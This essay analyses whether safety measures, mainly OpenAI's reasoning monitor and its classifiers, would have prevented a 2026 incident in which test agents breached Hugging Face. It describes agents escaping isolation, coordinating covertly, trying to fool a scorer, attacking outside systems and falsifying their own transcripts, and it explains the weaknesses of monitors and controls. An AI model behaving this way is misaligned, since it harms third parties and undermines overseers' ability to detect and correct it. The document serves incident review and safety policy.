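# Judging from public disclosures whether a safety measure would have prevented an AI incident

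## The question, and the incident used as the main example

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. (An agent is an AI model that can take actions such as running commands, opening files and calling other software, sometimes for days.) OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. In the report's plan of action, OpenAI writes that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems." The system scans a model's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works, and alerts staff to signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around safeguards.

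After an AI incident, companies often claim that a safety measure they have just adopted would have prevented it, and critics often claim the same of measures they think the company should already have had. The records that could settle these claims usually stay private.

Someone outside OpenAI can check the timing in that sentence against the company's own timeline. Agents in the test first reached the outside internet just after midnight (UTC) on July 8, were leaving one another messages by that afternoon, and took the first confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11. That is a little over three days, so there was time for a page more than a day ahead. An outsider can check very little else, because OpenAI did not publish which activity would have set off the alert, when it would have done so, or how many harmless runs the same monitor would have flagged in the same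 week.

### What the terms mean

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system harms someone or acts outside the limits its operator set, even if little damage follows. A *safety measure* is anything meant to stop or limit harm from an AI system. This definition is deliberately broad and includes a filter on a model's answers, a monitor, the isolation of a test machine from the internet, a person who has to approve an action, and a rule for when responders should shut down a test.

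A *prevention claim* is a statement that a named safety measure would have stopped a given incident had it been in place. It is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened had something been different. This makes it different from a recommendation. Monitoring a model's reasoning may be well worth the money even if it would not have changed anything in July. A ban on running that particular test would almost certainly have prevented the incident, but it might be a terrible general policy.

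A *post-mortem*, such as OpenAI's technical report, is a written account of what happened in an incident and why. The *internals* are the underlying material that only the company can see: logs, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), model reasoning, configurations, alert records and staff decisions. A *reviewer* is anyone outside the company who has to judge a prevention claim, such as a researcher, regulator, journalist, court or customer.

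### Who needs the answer

The question matters most in practice to people deciding which safety measures to install. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that summarises the technical report, the company now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and evaluation runs where a model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. Other companies run similar tests and will want to know whether to copy the rule. If monitoring would have paged staff a day early and they would have acted on it, it deserves a large share of a safety budget. If whoever received the page would have looked at it and let the test continue, the money would be better spent on the response process or stronger isolation.

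Courts may also need to decide whether a safety measure would have prevented an incident. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29, alleging a breach of the state's computer-access law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit." The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from other people's systems without permission, but it is not seeking damages, so the court may never have to decide whether a monitor would have worked. A court hearing a negligence case probably would, because the injured party generally has to show that the harm would not have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, had already asked for the logs in a letter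 of August 10 and raised "any potential negligence on the part of OpenAI."

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would prefer a simpler rule. "If you break it, you pay for it," he told a hearing on September 30, and *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes him as calling for product-liability standards for AI developers. Taken literally, his rule would spare the victim from proving that a better safeguard existed. But American courts judging a product's design often ask whether a safer design would have avoided the injury, so under product-liability law the victim might still have to show that a better safeguard would have prevented the incident.

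Legislators also use this judgement, because they mandate a safeguard in the belief that it works. Ten days after it became public that OpenAI was responsible for the break-out from the test environment, a reviewer in Congress could already identify two separate failures to ask about.

The isolation had failed, and OpenAI had not noticed in time. On July 31 the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) raised both failures in a letter, writing that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time." Which failure a law should address depends on which remedy would have worked. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) draws a different lesson, citing the incident as a reason for the mandatory independent audits in his own bill.

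Prevention claims also matter to customers. OpenAI stresses in the technical report that the test settings were "not reflective of OpenAI's production environments," meaning the products people pay for. A customer who accepts that the production safeguards would have caught the July agents has a reason to keep trusting those products, but it is a good reason only if the claim is sound.

### The incident in outline

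The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent receives a piece of software with a weakness and must produce a working attack on it. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to find out how dangerous the model could be and what safeguards it will need. If the model's usual restraints stayed on, the score would partly reflect those restraints instead of only what the model can do.

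For that reason OpenAI ran the test without its production classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products. The agents also lacked the production system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before any task) and the automatic review of risky actions. Monitoring of the agents' reasoning was absent for a different reason. OpenAI already used it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but had not extended it to these evaluations. This difference affects the value of the counterfactuals. Turning the classifiers on would have changed the July test and made it much less useful for OpenAI's purpose, whereas a silent monitor could have run alongside the test OpenAI wanted.

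The remaining measure was isolation. The agents worked in closed-off virtual computers, without direct internet access or a sanctioned way to talk to one another. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model.

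Many of the tasks may have had no solution. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those looked for ways to cheat. The agents got past the isolation, found one another, and set up an unsanctioned message board. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board; about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 unsolved ones.

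OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that the agents were after test solutions stored on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning with the help of AI tools, concluded that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached an answer. OpenAI's version did not, and OpenAI notes that the whole effort did not improve their score. The two careful accounts therefore differ even on the agents' motive, which is a question about what did happen rather than what would have happened.

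On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The breach ran from July 11 to July 13. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out on July 13.

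OpenAI learned of its own part in this a week later. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents were still running. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. By then, nine days had passed since data first left Hugging Face's server. Staff had seen the first warnings before the breach but had not permanently stopped the tests.

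The agents did little damage relative to the access they gained. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related test. Hugging Face found no effect on other public models or datasets. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data, though it found that agents had also used four accounts on other services during the attack. These findings all come from the companies' own investigations. They are plausible, since Hugging Face had strong reason to investigate thoroughly, but the harm was small in good part because of what the agents happened to be looking for.

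### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. The company said that it did not know which model was behind the intrusion and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI came forward on July 21 with a statement that described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI explained in an update that this model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Anyone who assessed the incident during that week was working from a description that OpenAI later had to clarify.

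By July 24 AI executives were calling for a fuller account, as Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete, without giving a date. On July 28 Hugging Face released a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which the software developer Willison (2026) called "extremely detailed." It reconstructs about 17,600 of the agent's actions from Hugging Face's platform logs and from agent logs that the company recovered during its response. Hugging Face is therefore one of the few parties outside OpenAI with its own raw evidence. But that evidence covers the attack from the target's side, and it cannot show how a monitor inside OpenAI would have responded to the agents' reasoning days earlier.

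OpenAI next presented the incident on August 6 at Black Hat, a large security conference. The technical report, the summary post and the report by Wijk and colleagues followed on August 26. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI had let the three work on its premises for six days in all.

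The official record since then consists mostly of questions. OpenAI answered Casar's request on August 31 by pointing to the published accounts, and Casar (2026) replied on September 2 that this was "insufficient" and that the logs were still missing. A week later Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Hawley opened a Senate probe. In a letter that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made public, he complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details." He asked 16 questions and set a deadline of October 1, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

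Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks," on September 30. Hawley said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to testify. None of these steps, including the hearing, produced an official finding on whether any safeguard would have stopped the agents. The August documents remain the main evidence on that question.

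### OpenAI's four claims

The paging claim has company. OpenAI makes three more in the technical report, under a heading which states that the guardrails it uses in production "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe." In one line each, the four are:

- Production classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk ExploitGym output as unsafe.
- The production system prompt, together with the software that runs OpenAI's coding product, can cut the tendency to compromise off-limits systems to under one percent of its usual level.
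- Automatic review, in which another model checks risky actions before they go ahead, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.
- Monitoring of reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI bases the four claims on its own tests, some of which it calls preliminary. Three of the claims are about flagging or paging, and OpenAI does not say outright in any of them that the breach would not have happened. Still, it treats them as lessons about prevention, and most readers will too.

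The three investigators from METR and Redwood were the obvious people to check OpenAI's claims, but they had agreed not to. Their terms with OpenAI limited them to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. Wijk and colleagues list "the effectiveness of safeguards" among the exclusions, along with the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was also out of scope.

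They address this once, in a footnote, writing that it was not their role to assess whether the classifiers would have prevented the attack, "though it seems likely they would have blocked many of the actions" involved. This informed guess lends the classifier claim some support because it comes from people who had seen the transcripts, the records of what individual agents did and wrote. The guess also concerns the safeguard that OpenAI had the strongest reason to leave off.

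OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. In its July update, it described that work as checking what the models had done in the two companies' networks and how other parties were affected. OpenAI does not mention CrowdStrike, or anyone else outside the company, testing what the missing safeguards would have done. A reader who sees three respected outside names attached to the August documents could easily assume that outsiders had tested this.

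### Three difficulties

The July test ran once, with no monitor on the agents' reasoning, so nobody observed what would have happened with one. OpenAI can later do a rerun, which means running a monitor on the recordings, to get evidence about what it would have flagged. But no one was paged about the agents' reasoning that week, so the recordings don't show how an engineer would have judged whether an alert was serious. They also don't show what the agents would have done if someone had closed one route and left the others open. Even OpenAI, with all the logs, has to infer those steps from what people and models usually do.

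Outsiders have seen only part of the evidence. Hugging Face has its own traces of the attack, and Wijk and colleagues saw a large set of transcripts under terms that let OpenAI redact non-public information from what they published. OpenAI holds the rest, and it has the most at stake in the answer. Claiming that today's monitoring would have caught the July agents implies that the weakness is now largely fixed, which is useful for OpenAI to tell customers and senators. This doesn't make the claim false, and OpenAI volunteered a great deal that embarrasses it, including the late discovery and the warnings it had missed. But reviewers seldom see the material that would count against the claim.

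When agents began leaving one another messages on July 8, they were a few of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI was launching, and nothing marked them as the ones that would matter. Their messages look like the start of a break-in now because we know the outcome. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was once one knows it, affects everyone who reads a post-mortem. It can make a company's new monitor look better than it is, because the people judging the monitor know which alerts were important. It can also lead people to judge the staff who were on duty unfairly. Hawley called OpenAI's failure to take stronger action once researchers knew of the agents' behaviour "reckless." He may be right, but he made that judgment in September, when he already knew the outcome.

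## Stating the claim precisely enough to judge it

OpenAI's claim about monitoring is more specific than most prevention claims. It specifies a system, a result (a page to the security team) and a time (more than a day before the breach). Two reviewers could still interpret it differently, and the evidence might support one interpretation and contradict the other.

The word "breached" could refer to either of two events in OpenAI's timeline. Agents first took confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11, and first ran their own commands on one at 16:07 that day. Before either event, by 08:30 on July 9, agents were already running code in a customer's workload at Modal, a cloud company. A page sent at 04:00 on July 10 would make OpenAI's sentence true, but it would have come almost twenty hours too late for Modal's customer.

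### What the claim has to specify

Before anyone can judge a prevention claim, it has to settle six things:

- which safety measure it is about
- which version of that measure
- which systems the measure would have covered
- from what date
- what else stays as it was
- what counts as prevented

Readers can easily overlook which version of a safety measure a claim refers to. In one place OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. A few pages later it reports what looks like the same result for Codex, its coding product. An outsider who wanted to repeat the test would not know which of the two to use.

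OpenAI says it is still "ramping up deployment" of the monitor, with the goal of covering every workload in which a model has tools. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "currently deployed" which tests the monitor covered in late August. To judge the claim, they have to assume that it would have covered ExploitGym in July.

The monitor's assumed start date can change the agents themselves. Agents were already leaving one another messages during training runs in May, and the research model was partly trained while that improvised channel was open. Had the monitor been running then, staff might have closed the channel, and the model might have turned out differently. A monitor that started on July 7, when the hacking tests resumed after an outage, would have monitored the same model that went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's wording, "at the time of the incident," suggests a July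 start.

The claim also needs to specify what else changes. OpenAI's expanded monitoring comes with a new rule that staff who are paged should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring with that rule is a different measure from monitoring alone, and OpenAI does not say which one its claim is about.

### Five claims that sound alike

"It would have caught this" can mean any of the following:

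1. The measure would have flagged the activity.
2. The flag would have reached a person.
3. That person would have acted on it.
4. The action would have stopped this course of events.
5. The harm would not have happened by any other route either.

Each of these needs evidence that the one before it does not. A filter that blocks automatically can skip the second and third. OpenAI's claims about flagging and paging cover only the first two, but a legislator deciding whether to require monitoring needs to know about the last two.

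When OpenAI's automatic review flags an action as risky, it either blocks the action or asks the user to confirm it. An automated test with tens of thousands of agents has no user to ask. Until OpenAI specifies what the system would have done instead, readers can't tell whether a flag in July would have stopped anything.

A safety measure can stop one course of events without averting the harm. In a standard example from philosophy, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing the first pull the trigger, holds fire. Stopping the first assassin would not have saved the dictator, because the second would have fired. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Something similar was possible in July. On July 9 an agent got past one layer of the isolation, and later that night a second agent did the same independently, so a measure that stopped only the first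 would have delayed the breach of that layer by a few hours.

### What to hold fixed

Judging a claim about what would have happened requires a rule for how much of the real world to keep the same. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known rule in 1973, which ranks all the ways the world could have been by how closely they resemble the actual one. Under this rule, "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but not C.

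The judgment then depends on what "closer" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis typically keeps the past exactly as it was until just before A. One small break in the laws of nature then brings A about, and events continue as usual. He did not allow "backtracking," which means reasoning from A back to what must have been different earlier for A to happen.

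The ban on backtracking is the part a reviewer will use most. The right comparison is with an OpenAI that had the monitor but was otherwise exactly as careful as it was. A company that monitored its hacking tests might also have been more careful in general, with better isolation and quicker responders, and so might have avoided the breach, but that would not show that the monitor works.

Lewis also accepted that context matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals recounts the philosopher W. V. Quine's question of whether Caesar, had he been in charge in the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb or catapults. The answer depends on whether we give him the weapons of 1950 or leave him with his own. Lewis thought the speaker's purpose helps to settle such cases.

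OpenAI's claim is about what would have happened in July if the monitor it had in August had been running. That is useful to another company deciding whether to install such a monitor now. Someone judging whether OpenAI was negligent should instead ask what would have happened with a monitor OpenAI already had in July, such as the one it was using on its internal coding work. The answers could differ because OpenAI revised its monitoring after the incident.

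Statisticians more often follow Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who treats a counterfactual as a change to one part of a model. Models of this kind, built from "structural equations," now dominate the philosophical discussion too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. For a monitor, a simple version would be:

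- flag = *f*(monitor, what the agents do)
- page = *g*(flag, alert rules)
- action = *h*(page, how staff judge pages)
- harm = *k*(action, other routes open to the agents)

An intervention sets one variable by hand, here "monitor = on," and leaves *f*, *g*, *h* and *k* unchanged. To apply this to a past event, an analyst first uses what is known about it to estimate the background conditions, such as how persistent the agents were and how staff treated alerts. The analyst then sets the variable and works through the equations.

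Pearl's method holds fixed how each step works but lets the results change. Staff in July might have acted differently because they would have received a page, but their habits in judging pages have to stay the same. If the claim also includes the new 30-minute rule, it replaces *h* as well and becomes a claim about two measures.

Courts ask the simpler question of whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's lapse. *Causation in the law* (Moore, 2001) describes this "but for" test as the usual way to establish factual causation. A second stage, "proximate cause," limits how far responsibility extends. In a negligence case, the test replaces the careless act with the care the law required, not the greatest care imaginable, and leaves everything else unchanged. The standard of proof is normally no higher than "more likely than not." The test works poorly when two causes were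 each enough to produce the harm, because whoever is responsible for one can argue that the other would have produced it anyway.

The claim can be that the measure would have made the harm much less likely, rather than certain to be prevented. Lewis allowed for counterfactuals about chance like this one. They fit AI incidents better, because an agent or a tired engineer can behave differently on a second attempt at the same task. The available data may support only a wide range of estimates for the chance of harm.

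### A safer test, or no test

The classifier claim shows how much can depend on a missing detail. ExploitGym consists of tasks that OpenAI's production classifiers are meant to block. If the classifiers were on, an agent could trigger them in the first minutes of a run by doing the task OpenAI had assigned it.

OpenAI reports that the classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym output as unsafe. That is easy to believe, but it is weak evidence that they would have detected the breach. The heading above the passage refers more broadly to detecting "the Hugging Face incident," while the evidence under it concerns the models' output on the test. OpenAI does not report whether the classifiers can distinguish an agent attacking its assigned target from one attacking Hugging Face.

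Adding a detail to a counterfactual can reverse its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Nelson Goodman's example: if I had struck this match, it would have lit, but if I had struck it in a room without oxygen, it would not have. The condition "with classifiers on" needs a detail of that kind, and there are at least three candidates.

If the classifiers had blocked what they flagged, most agents could not have attempted their tasks, and OpenAI would have had no useful score. The breach would very probably not have happened, for much the same reason that cancelling the test would have prevented it.

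Or the classifiers might only have recorded flags. The test would then have gone ahead, and the several hundred agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been hard to pick out from the huge numbers flagged while doing sanctioned work.

A third possibility is a classifier adjusted to allow attacks on the assigned target and block all others. Testing with it would have been safer, and it may well be worth building, but it is not the production classifier, and OpenAI reports no results for it.

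OpenAI does not seem to regard the production classifiers as a fix for this kind of test, since its plan of action still includes testing hacking ability without blocking classifiers and relies on stronger isolation to make that safe. The claim makes more sense as reassurance about OpenAI's products, where the classifiers are on and should block a customer who asks for this kind of work. As a claim about the July test, it comes close to saying only that the incident would not have happened if the test had not run. Wijk and colleagues are probably right to guess that the classifiers would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but those would have included much of the sanctioned work.

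### From "would refer" to "would have prevented"

On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police. The Next Web (2026) later reported OpenAI's statement that, under its updated policies, the shooter's conversations "would have been referred to police" if discovered today.

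In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that under the new protocol "we would refer the account" to law enforcement "if it were discovered today" (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary was describing what OpenAI would do now, and did not claim in the letter that a referral would have prevented the shooting.

The letter concerns only the third of the five claims. The events in the first two did happen: an automated system detected the account, and people at OpenAI reviewed it. They banned it but did not refer it because, according to O'Leary, they had not identified "credible and imminent planning." The new criteria are more flexible and allow for a user who never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack.

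O'Leary writes that OpenAI brought in outside experts to help refine its criteria "several months ago" but does not say when the new criteria took effect. If they took effect before the shooting on February 10, they did not prevent it, presumably because nobody applied them to an account closed in June 2025. A claim that the new criteria would have prevented the shooting has to assume either that they were in place by that June or that OpenAI also had a rule for reviewing old bans.

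Even the choice of measure is in dispute. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), victims' lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but the company's global affairs team overruled them. If so, a rule that managers could not overrule the investigators might have been enough, without looser criteria for alerting the police. No court has tested the allegation. The shooter's conversations would help settle the question, but OpenAI has refused to give them to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

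The police already knew the shooter. They had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had detained the shooter for assessment more than once, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). They had also seized guns from the home a couple of years earlier, but the guns were returned after a successful court petition. A referral from OpenAI would have given the police newer information and perhaps grounds to act again.

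Canadian law lets police seize guns without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds to think someone is a danger, and a judge can then ban that person from having guns for up to five years. A five-year ban imposed in the summer of 2025 would still have been in force in February, but a 30-day emergency order would have expired long before then.

It is harder to say whether a ban would have kept this gun from this person. Three days after the attack, B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) stated that the police had never seized the main weapon used at the school and did not know where it came from. If it was already in the house in June, a search might have found it, but if the shooter got it later, the police might have searched and found nothing. Their investigation was still open in July, according to B.C. RCMP's *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation*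 (2026).

The ban on the shooter's first ChatGPT account is a small example of how a safety measure can block one route to harm but leave another open. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed until after the shooting.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. Weichel quotes its filing: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." "Could" is a much easier standard to meet than "would," and the public facts support it, because a call could believably have led to a search, a ban and no shooting. They don't yet show that this sequence was more likely than not, which is roughly what the "but for" test requires.

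MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the victims' cases and argues that much of the evidence on causation is in British Columbia, with police, mental health providers and school officials. OpenAI is correct about where the evidence is, though the argument serves its interests. Complete access to OpenAI's records could show what its reviewers saw and who decided against a referral, but not what the police would have done with one.

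### A vague claim, rewritten

"Better monitoring would have prevented the Hugging Face breach" is how a hurried reader might sum up OpenAI's technical report. Here is a version that someone could judge:

> Suppose OpenAI's reasoning monitor, in the version and with the alert settings in use on August 26, 2026, had covered every ExploitGym run from July 7. Suppose also that the models, tasks, isolation, staff and rules for responders had been as they were in July. Then the monitor would have paged the security team before 04:38 UTC on July 10, the team would have stopped the runs before any agent took non-public data from Hugging Face, and no OpenAI agent would have taken such data by any other route before the end of July.

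This wording is clumsy, but it lets a reviewer judge each part separately. They might accept that the page would have gone out but doubt that the team would have stopped anything. The end date matters because OpenAI had already halted and restarted its hacking tests once that month, and without a date, a pause that delayed the breach by a week could count as prevention. A reviewer could add the new 30-minute rule, but that would make it a different claim, possibly with a different answer, because the staff who looked into an earlier alert in June had let the test continue.

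## Finding out who chose the evidence and what is missing

To judge the rewritten claim, a reviewer would need to know what the agents had written by the early hours of July 10. OpenAI holds those records and decided which of them anyone else would see. A company can shape a disclosure a great deal without writing anything false, by choosing which dates outsiders examine, which questions they answer, which sample of records they get, what they must cut, which models they can run, how long they have, and when everything is published.

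After most incidents, a reviewer has to guess who chose the evidence and what is missing. The METR and Redwood investigation is a useful exception because Wijk and colleagues wrote down the terms of their investigation and measured how much of the record they received.

### The terms

The date range is the easiest choice to check. A reviewer can find the earliest warning and the last harmful act in any published account, then see whether the investigators' window covers both. OpenAI set the window at June 26 to July 13, but its own technical report describes events outside those dates, which the outside investigators could not examine. OpenAI writes that agents were leaving one another notes by May 12, that an internal team noticed such messages and forbidden internet access around May 26, and that agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure on July 19.

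OpenAI started the window on June 26 because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the internal service the agents were misusing, and ended it on July 13 because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates suit a study of the attack but not of prevention, because they leave out the late-May sighting, the earliest known point at which someone at OpenAI could have stepped in. Only OpenAI has described that sighting. The window also included little evidence from June, since almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. On June 27, responders traced an alert to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. The list of questions didn't cover that decision, even though it fell inside the window.

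A reviewer can see what a company kept off such a list by comparing it with what the investigators wanted to ask. METR had already published its own list of questions for such investigations. Of the seven questions OpenAI agreed to, six have close counterparts on METR's list. Three of METR's topics are missing: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the nature of the test contributed to the behaviour. It was worth asking, because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the test's targets are impossible to attack in the way the task demands, and an impossible task gives an agent a strong incentive to cheat. It is also the question most likely to shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

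Redactions can be visible or hidden. OpenAI limited the investigators to 30 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, out of more than 100 in their private report to the company, but the investigators marked the paraphrases that replaced the others, so readers can see those redactions. They also stated at the top of the report that, except where they said so, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A reviewer should look for a statement like that in any outside report, and worry if there isn't one.

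A company's feedback can also change a report in ways readers can't see. After feedback from OpenAI, the investigators corrected errors and also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They write in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting. They stand by their conclusions. The footnote is unusually candid, and it gives readers a reason to put more weight on the report's counts than on its tone.

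The effect of limited time is harder to assess, because nobody can say what investigators would have found on a seventh day. The work they list as unfinished gives some indication. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve AI-assisted searches over the full set of transcripts, but did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of them, including one on how agents evaded security checks.

The publication date matters because it helps show who spoke first and whether the other side could respond. The investigators first saw OpenAI's report on the day both reports came out, so they could not comment on the prevention claims before journalists wrote about them. OpenAI had controlled the pace since July, when, according to Fortune, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions by saying that the company was still investigating. That can be an honest answer. In the same month, Anthropic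 discovered that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. It published about a week after the discovery and later had to withdraw part of what it had said.

### How much of the record they saw

The choice of sample deserves the most attention and is usually the hardest to check. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when they asked for broader data. On their second visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI had assembled these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. A sample chosen that way over-represents agents that joined the attack and is likely to miss agents that played a part without using any of the expected words.

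The investigators could test whether the set of transcripts was complete because they also had a nearly complete copy of the agents' message board. They drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. A complete set would include a transcript for every message's writer.

| When | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | Messages whose author was in the set |
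|---|---|---|---|
| Start of first visit, July 29 | about 80 | signs of the intrusion | not measured |
| Second visit, August 5–6 | about 285 | signs of the intrusion | roughly 25 to 40% of those about the attack |
| Third visit, August 15–16 | about 1,300 | the earlier set, plus agents found by a simple search for use of the main board | well over 95% of all messages |

The middle figure took several attempts to estimate. Of the first 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify who wrote only three of them. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly for who wrote the same 15 messages and identified six. It then did the same for about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of them to their authors. The true share was probably a little higher,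 since the search missed some authors.

For the last set, the search traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact actions that wrote them and found a likely author for six more. That result just barely supports "well over 95%", because a set that covered exactly 95 percent of messages would do that well about once in 27 tries. Many transcripts also had gaps or ended early, so the investigators estimated that they could read a bit over 90 percent of the agents' board activity.

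The check would not reveal a missing agent that had worked without the main board, because OpenAI selected the last set by looking for agents that had used that board, and the investigators tested the set with messages from it. The investigators found some communication elsewhere and judged it a small minority. A larger gap for a prevention claim is that the set leaves out harmless runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,300 or so in the set were those already connected with the trouble. Nobody could therefore use the set to estimate a monitor's false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless activity it flags.

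### What the fuller sample changed

After the first visit, the investigators wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. After the second, they better understood the agents' reasoning about ethical limits but were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. With the third set of evidence, they could tell who wrote and read each message, and they pieced together large joint projects in which a few coordinating agents handed out work to many others. They also found that they had mistaken the name of one of these coordinators, which appeared throughout the messages, for the name of a project phase.

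The third visit also revealed that agents had altered some of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" once they had the fuller data (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

The investigators could easily have published before seeing the more complete data. On August 3 they proposed a broader set, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data, saying that the full set would take substantial extra time to put together. The investigators agreed on condition that they could describe the gaps, and their next draft included the low coverage figure. OpenAI repeated the check, got a similar result, and invited them back to work on a more complete set. If everyone had published in early August, readers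 would have had an independent report by the same respected people, but it would not have included the altered records and would have been much vaguer about what the agents were doing.

Agents falsified recorded actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. The investigators found only small, obvious tests but cannot rule out subtler falsifications. They also searched for agents manipulating their written reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. OpenAI's paging claim depends on a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, so the falsifications probably weaken it less than they would a claim about a monitor that sees only actions.

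The evidence on timing is weaker. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The investigators estimated when actions happened from moments when an agent happened to learn the time. They checked this method partly against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved, and found the estimates accurate in most cases. The estimates are good enough to establish the day a project began, but a reviewer would want OpenAI's own timestamps to assess a claim about a page being sent by a particular hour.

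### The missing model and the AI analysts

The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The best way to study the last steps of a prevention claim would be to restart the model from some point in the week, block one of its routes, and watch what it tries next. OpenAI's precaution was reasonable for a model that had just broken into another company, but it made this test impossible.

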